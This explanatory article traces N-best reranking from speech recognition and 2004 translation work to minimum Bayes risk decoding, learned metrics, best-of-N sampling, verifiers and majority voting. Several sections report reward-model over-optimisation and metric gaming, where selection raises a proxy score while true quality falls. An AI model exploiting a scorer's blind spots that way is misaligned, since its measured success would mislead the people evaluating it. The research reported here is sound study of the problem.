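These scores all use three reference translations, so the baseline scores 28.3 here instead of 31.6. The human translations scored 35.8. With about 1,000 candidates, Och and colleagues reported that the optimal oracle reached 113% of the human score (112% by the figures in their table) and the round-robin oracle reached 88.5%. The baseline's first choices reached 79.2%.

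The 113% arises because BLEU rewards particular wording. One translator may write "remarkable achievements" and another "notable success". Among 1,000 candidates, a few will happen to repeat one translator's phrases, and the optimal oracle picks those. Most of the advantage disappears when its picks are scored against other translators' versions. The machine output was often ungrammatical, and it is unlikely that the list contained better translations than the professionals' work.

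The round-robin score probably underestimates what good selection could achieve, because an oracle using a single reference can reject a good candidate that uses different words. Even so, it was 3.4 points above the baseline. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 candidates raised the optimal score by 1.8 points but the round-robin score by only 0.3, so most of the longer list's apparent benefit was closer agreement with particular references.

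### Why the parser didn't help

The simplest way to use a parser is to add the log of its probability for each candidate to the sum. This seemed to make the translations significantly worse. Och and colleagues then compared the average log probabilities that the parser gave to different translations of the same sentences. The baseline's first choices averaged −147.2, the oracle's choices −148.5 and the human translations −154.9, so the parser gave the machine output a higher probability than the human translations.

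A statistical parser assigns a probability to a sentence's words as well as its structure, so common words raise the probability even when they fit together badly. The machine output contained more common words and fewer words that the parser had never seen than the human translations. The baseline's language models already favoured such output. Length may also have contributed, because each extra word lowers a sentence's probability and the baseline tended to leave words out. Och and colleagues tried dividing the parser's probability by the probabilities of the individual words, but this did not improve the results.

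The tools also "repaired" bad sentences. When the program that labels parts of speech processed "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", it marked "achievements" as a verb, because an English sentence normally has one there. A feature that checked for missing verbs would not have detected the error. Och and colleagues suggested that the tools did badly because they had been trained on complete, well-edited newspaper sentences, and these examples support that explanation.

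Their other explanations are less convincing. They suggested that 1,000 candidates might have been too few, and *Re-Ranking*, a survey page, reports that Hasan, Zens and Ney saw gains in 2007 with lists of up to 10,000. But in the 2004 experiment even the round-robin oracle gained more than three points on the existing lists, and quadrupling their length added almost nothing. A bigger problem may have been that the candidates differed little in word order, so the syntactic models had little to choose between.

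Och and colleagues also suspected that tuning overfitted when there were many features. Overfitting could explain why the combination gained only 0.4 points over Model 1, but not why single features failed, since those tests tuned only about 11 weights on 993 sentences. They also suggested that the parsers had too little training data, about a hundredth as much as the baseline. More data might have helped, but the phrase-order features were trained on the full training set and still gained no more than 0.4 points.

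Computing time was a more definite limit. The model that linked whole English trees to Chinese words ran for about five days on ten processors and covered only 237 of the 878 test sentences, all short. Among the tuning sentences it processed, it scored the oracle's choice above the baseline's 61% of the time. The version that used tree fragments covered 98% of the lists and had the best result of any syntactic feature. Grammar may therefore have helped, but too little for an 878-sentence test to detect. Och and colleagues suggested that BLEU scores might also not have reflected grammatical improvements, but they reported no human ratings that could settle the matter.

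### Choosing the candidate with the least expected error

Reranking can also improve a result without adding a new model. A speech recogniser normally returns the most probable sentence, which is the best policy if the aim is to get whole sentences exactly right. Word error rate gives credit for partly correct sentences, so a different choice can be better. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, chose the hypothesis Wᵢ that minimises

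Σₖ P(Wₖ | X) × errors(Wᵢ, Wₖ)

To score a hypothesis Wᵢ, the program treats each hypothesis Wₖ on the list in turn as the correct answer, counts the word errors Wᵢ would then contain, and multiplies that count by the probability of Wₖ given the sound X. The sum of these products is the expected error of Wᵢ. The program picks the hypothesis with the lowest expected error, which statisticians call the minimum Bayes risk. Stolcke and colleagues improved recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech with this method.

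Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, illustrated the idea with a list of ten hypotheses, none of them correct, for a speaker who had said "I'm doing fine". The most probable was "I do inside", at 0.16, which gets all three words wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11. But the hypotheses that began with "by" had a combined probability of 0.45, those with "doing" in the middle 0.49, and those that ended in "fine" 0.28. The expected number of correct words in "by doing fine" is the sum of these, 1.22, compared with 0.79 for "I do inside". Choosing "by doing fine" leaves one error instead of three.

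The formula works for translation if a translation measure replaces the count of word errors. In *When is more search useful?* (2026), Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins cite a 2004 paper by Kumar and Byrne as a source of the method. Researchers now draw N candidates at random from a neural translation model and choose the one most similar, on average, to all of them. If only identical outputs counted as similar, this would be a majority vote. The work grows with N², so 1,024 candidates require about a million comparisons per sentence.

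### Learned metrics

The similarity measure is now usually a neural network such as COMET, trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Some of these metrics compare a translation with a reference. Others, called quality-estimation metrics, need only the source text and the translation. A quality-estimation metric can score each candidate separately, which takes N evaluations instead of N² and is closer to ordinary N-best rescoring.

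Adding candidates raises the metric by less and less. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues drew 1,024 translations for each of 960 source sentences. With one model, about 60% of the sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving. In the minimum Bayes risk tests, however, they used the same COMET model to choose and evaluate the translations, which can be misleading, as the 2004 oracle results showed.

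In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested the method with human raters. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, used various metrics to select among them, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which builds one translation by taking the most probable next word or word fragment at each step. Raters made professional-style error annotations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every version of a passage.

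Selecting translations with a single metric generally did not improve human ratings over greedy decoding, and in some language pairs it made them significantly worse. Evaluating with a different metric did not reveal the problem, apparently because learned metrics share some mistakes. Selecting with MetricX-QE raised the average score on another metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 to 84.4, although the raters considered those translations worse than the greedy ones.

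One mistake in reranking was to favour fluent but wrong translations. In a Chinese passage, a seller says an order hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues pointed out that a metric that compares candidates only with one another can reward an error that many of them contain.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected with one metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggested that those gains came from better fluency, and that newer models are already fluent without selection. But when they selected translations by averaging each candidate's rank across many metrics, including older ones that match words, human raters found the results significantly better than greedy decoding's. A candidate that scores well only because of one metric's weakness is less likely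 to rank highly on the others.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluates competing systems. Before the 2025 human evaluation, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) then compared that ranking with human ratings in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Of the 36 teams, 11 reported using minimum Bayes risk selection and nine reported using quality estimation.

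In the headline results, the automatic and human rankings differed most for Shy-hunyuan-MT. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters generally placed it lower. Its developers had used metrics as a reward during training. Because this discrepancy doesn't involve reranking, it shows that optimising for a metric can inflate scores on that metric, but not that choosing from a list can do so.

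Two other entrants allow a closer comparison because the organisers also evaluated the models they were based on. Laniqo started from EuroLLM-9B and used both minimum Bayes risk selection and quality estimation. CommandA-WMT started from Command A and used minimum Bayes risk selection. In the automatic ranking, 1 is the best possible score, and the human scores are out of 100.

| Language pair and system | Automatic rank | Human score |
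|---|---|---|
| English–Italian: EuroLLM-9B | 15.2 | 56.6 |
| English–Italian: Laniqo | 7.6 | 53.4 |
| English–Czech: Command A | 8.8 | 76.4 |
| English–Czech: CommandA-WMT | 3.6 | 82.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic: Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic: CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 34.6 |

Laniqo's automatic rank was far better than EuroLLM-9B's, but people rated its translations significantly lower. CommandA-WMT had a better automatic rank than Command A in all seven language pairs where the organisers used their full set of metrics and people rated both systems, and a higher human score in five of them. Its human score collapsed in Arabic, probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that quality-estimation metrics typically don't check for. Both teams had also retrained their models, so selection is only one possible cause of the differences.

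Reranked systems can also translate very well. Algharb used minimum Bayes risk selection and quality estimation on top of a 14-billion-parameter model. It came only fourth in the automatic ranking for English–Chinese, but human raters put it first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation.

By 2026 some researchers had stopped using learned metrics to choose among candidate translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took sets of eight translations by different systems from the 2025 evaluation and tested how often various selectors picked the one that people had rated highest. The learned metrics picked it between 11% and 18% of the time, while random choice would pick it 12.5% of the time.

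Wu and colleagues did better by asking a large language model to compare the translations two at a time. They showed it each pair in both orders, because its choice sometimes depended on which translation came first, and then selected the translation with the best win-loss record. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, this method found the top-rated translation 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. They used the method to select their 2026 entry but reported no human ratings of the result.

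Part of the remaining error may lie in the human ratings. In the 2025 evaluation, different raters' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian, so even a perfect judge of translation would often disagree with the ratings.

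## How close is best-of-N sampling to N-best rescoring?

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N complete answers to a prompt and the program returns the one that a scoring function rates highest. In the notation of Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, the output is

argmax v(yₙ), for y₁, …, y_N drawn from g(· | x)

where x is the prompt, g the method of generating answers and v the scoring function. Because g can be any method that produces complete outputs, including a beam search, N-best rescoring fits this definition too. Recent papers usually mean random sampling, in which the model picks each next word or word fragment by chance, according to the probabilities it has computed.

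| | N-best rescoring | Best-of-N sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The top N results of a search | N random draws |
| Repeats | None, because the search merges identical sentences | Possible |
| Work to make the list | Grew with about the square root of N in the exact 1989 search | Grows in proportion to N |
| Final score | Usually a weighted sum that includes the first model's score | Often the new scorer's rating alone |

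Random draws suit open-ended writing, where a beam search on a language model often produces dull, repetitive text. In speech recognition, dropping the first model's score would have been a mistake because, as Novosad's results confirm, that score was the only link to the sound. A scorer for a language model's answers can read the whole prompt, so it doesn't depend on the generator for evidence. The generator's probabilities can also be a poor guide to quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of summaries from their best models. A baseline model's log probability agreed with people's preferences no more than 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their trained scorers agreed 62% of the time.

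Those scorers were reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model r learns to make

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

match their choices. Only differences between scores affect this probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it also avoids the tuning of weights that took up so much of the speech groups' effort. But N still needs tuning.

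### Verifiers for school mathematics

A verifier is a scorer that predicts whether an answer is correct. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 school problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A language model that made one mistake early in a solution rarely recovered, so they let it try many times:

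1. They trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict the labels.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier picked one.

A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain comparable to making the model 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues.

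Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two passes through the data. With more training, the accuracy of its single answers kept improving, but its 100 attempts at a problem became less varied and more often included no correct answer. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the list grew to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They thought that a longer search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

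Step 2 resembles how BBN trained its neural network in 1992 on the wrong sentences in N-best lists. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) repeated the process over three rounds. They used the correct solutions to improve the generator and both correct and incorrect ones to train the verifier. Their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, choosing from 64 solutions, did better on GSM8K than the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model.

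### Coverage and false positives

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. It is the counterpart of the oracle score in speech and translation. If each sample is independently right with probability p, coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, 20 samples include a right answer 88% of the time. A perfect checker would find it every time.

Now suppose that the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and that the program returns a random answer from those that pass. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 are right and all pass, as do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. So 100 of the 145 passing answers are right, or 69%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change this proportion.

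| Samples | Coverage | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

If f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the ceiling on accuracy is p / (p + (1 − p) × f). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the general point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling cannot reduce a checker's false positives, so those errors limit accuracy however much computing power is available.

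A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so f is effectively zero and accuracy can rise with coverage. Unit tests check a program's output exactly against the expected results, but only on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if no test covers a case where it fails. A learned verifier or reward model only estimates quality, so it can misjudge any answer.

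In the table, accuracy levels off but never falls. It can fall in practice if a wrong answer counts as worse than no answer, because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems produce a passing answer early, so extra samples mostly affect the hard ones. For a problem with p = 0.001 and the same checker, only 2% of passing answers are right, so it would be better to give no answer. On two sets of programming problems whose tests had limited coverage, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10. BBN faced the same trade-off in 1992, when its flight-information system did worse with 20 hypotheses than with five.

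Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. Stronger generators produce fewer wrong outputs, although *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that those wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. The first effect can outweigh the second. In the example above, a model that is right half the time would have a ceiling of 91%, even if 10% of its wrong answers passed instead of 5%.

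Adding judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that if the judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. For example, if each of three judges has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of them will accept it 65% of the time.

### Over-optimisation

A learned scorer can do well on ordinary tests and still pick bad answers in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for 1% of them, which are bad but get its highest scores. It will still order at least 98% of random pairs correctly. But 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of these bad answers, and best-of-N will then return one. With 1,000 samples, a bad result is almost certain. This is an example of over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality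 falls while the score keeps rising.

Researchers measure how hard best-of-N selects by how far it moves the output away from what the model would normally write. Suppose that no two answers have the same score, and that a given answer scores higher than a fraction F of all samples. It wins only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, and it could have been any of the N draws. Best-of-N therefore makes it N × F^(N − 1) times as likely as a single draw would. The average logarithm of this ratio, taken over the winning answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

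log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3. Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula in 2020. Welleck and colleagues cite later work by Beirami and others showing that it is an upper bound, because samples can repeat. If a model always wrote the same answer, selection would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

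Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to plot over-optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its choices. The proxies then selected answers, and the gold model scored the winners. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

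R = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the improvement over a single sample and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. That is twice the distance and so four times the divergence. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the decline is slow. If the peak were at N = 100, the curve would return to zero at about N = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

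If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the highest score would partly select for high noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would still rise. The fall therefore requires a different kind of error, such as the bad 1% above. BBN's 1994 lattice search had a similar problem with its much larger set of sentences.

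The gold model was a stand-in for human judges. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier asked people to judge summaries from models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but people liked them less after heavy training, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences. In a separate best-of-N test, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they chose summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they chose by a reward model.

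Better training data delays over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that above this number, more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new scaling law that includes the amount of preference data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-N and for another optimisation method.

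Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, observed the decline with answers that are either right or wrong. They had three language models each generate 512 answers to every one of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and used a general-purpose reward model to select among them. As N grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell, so the scores alone were not enough to determine where to stop.

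Schweisthal and colleagues' method for choosing N needs only one graded answer per problem, plus a pool of ungraded ones. In an estimate of best-of-N accuracy, the graded answer has a weight of N × F^(N − 1), where F is the fraction of the pool that ranks at or below it. For N = 10, an answer at the middle of the ranking has a weight of only 0.02, while one at the very top has a weight of 10. Estimates for large N therefore depend on a few top-ranked answers and are unreliable. To account for this, one of the two selection rules they propose chooses the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement, or a single sample if no bound is above zero.

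Theorists have disagreed about whether best-of-N is a good method even when N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe selection by a learned reward model as standard practice where answers can't be checked directly. Huang and others had found best-of-N suboptimal, judging it by the expected true reward and the reward model by the squared error of its scores. Sriraman and Block objected that people usually supply only comparisons, so the numerical size of a reward has little meaning. They instead judged best-of-N by its win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh sample, with ties counting as half. They judged the reward model by how often it orders a random pair wrongly.

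Under these definitions, Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N is optimal if N is properly tuned. There is little reason to make N very large. Even with a perfect scorer, the win rate is N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best. That is 80% for N = 4 and 99% for N = 99, so increasing N further adds almost nothing and gives an imperfect scorer more chances to go wrong. They also proposed a variant that penalises answers the model would rarely write, and proved that its performance does not decline as N grows. The penalty restores a role for the first model's probabilities, which N-best rescoring had kept in the sum.

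### Choosing by agreement

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. The model writes N solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each and picks the most common one. Voting therefore relies on repeated answers, which add nothing to best-of-N. It adds up solutions that reach the same answer by different reasoning, much as the exact algorithm of 1989 added up different timings of the same words.

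With enough samples, voting picks the model's most probable answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and each wrong one is rarer, voting will find it, even though a single sample is wrong 90% of the time. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.2, more samples make voting more likely to pick it. A verifier could still find the right answer in that case, because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one.

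Voting and scoring can also be combined. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score. Cobbe and colleagues instead took a vote among only the verifier's top-ranked solutions. The best results came from using the top three to five of 100 samples, or about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting among several solutions gives some protection against a single wrong one with a high score.

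*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) showed that majority voting is minimum Bayes risk selection in which two solutions count as similar only if their final answers match. This explains why voting works better on random samples than on beam search results, since random samples give an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability.

### What the citations show

Welleck and colleagues trace reranking to parsing and speech recognition, but for best-of-N they cite parsing papers, Charniak and Johnson (2005) and Pauls and Klein (2009). They describe the older practice as changing a search for the single best output so that it returns the top N. Chow and Schwartz did this to the Viterbi search in 1989. But similar methods can have separate origins, and a survey written afterwards can group methods by how they work without showing what their inventors had read.

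Cobbe and colleagues name two similar methods, neither from speech. *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (Nichols, Gao and Gomez, 2020) describes one of them, a program that took turns with a person to write a story. A language model sampled several next sentences, and a second model, trained on people's choices, picked one. People found 39.8% of the unranked sentences acceptable, compared with 62 of 100 selected ones. Nichols and colleagues mention beam search as an alternative, citing a 2003 translation paper, but they cite nothing on N-best lists or reranking.

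The other, from *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), is much closer to the old method. A beam search produced the ten most probable formulas for a school mathematics problem, and a trained ranker chose among them. This raised accuracy on a Chinese test set from 80.8% to 85.4%. As with a verifier, the ranker's score replaced the generator's. Cobbe and colleagues call this concurrent work, so it was not a source for their own.

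Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to learning to rank, a field that trains programs to order search results. One of the papers they cite for it dates from 1989, the year of BBN's first N-best paper. Their only citation of speech recognition research is a 1977 report, which they cite for beam search. They also cite two researchers from the history of N-best lists, but for other work: Richard Schwartz of BBN for a paper on writing headlines, and Franz Josef Och for one on automatic evaluation.

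None of this rules out an influence. Cobbe and colleagues do not cite Stiennon and colleagues either, although both groups worked at OpenAI and the earlier paper used best-of-N only a year before. Reranking was also common enough by then that a researcher might have used it without looking for a source. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-N is "also known as rejection sampling or reranking", so the older name was in use at OpenAI by 2022. But these papers credit learning to rank and the storytelling work, not BBN.

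Bertsch and colleagues found that self-consistency, which chooses an answer by voting, and several other recent methods were also forms of minimum Bayes risk selection. The inventors of these methods had not mentioned the connection, and some had started from different ideas, such as voting theory or the estimation of probability densities. As a result, they often missed improvements that translation researchers had already found, such as using one set of samples as candidates and a separate, more representative set to score them.
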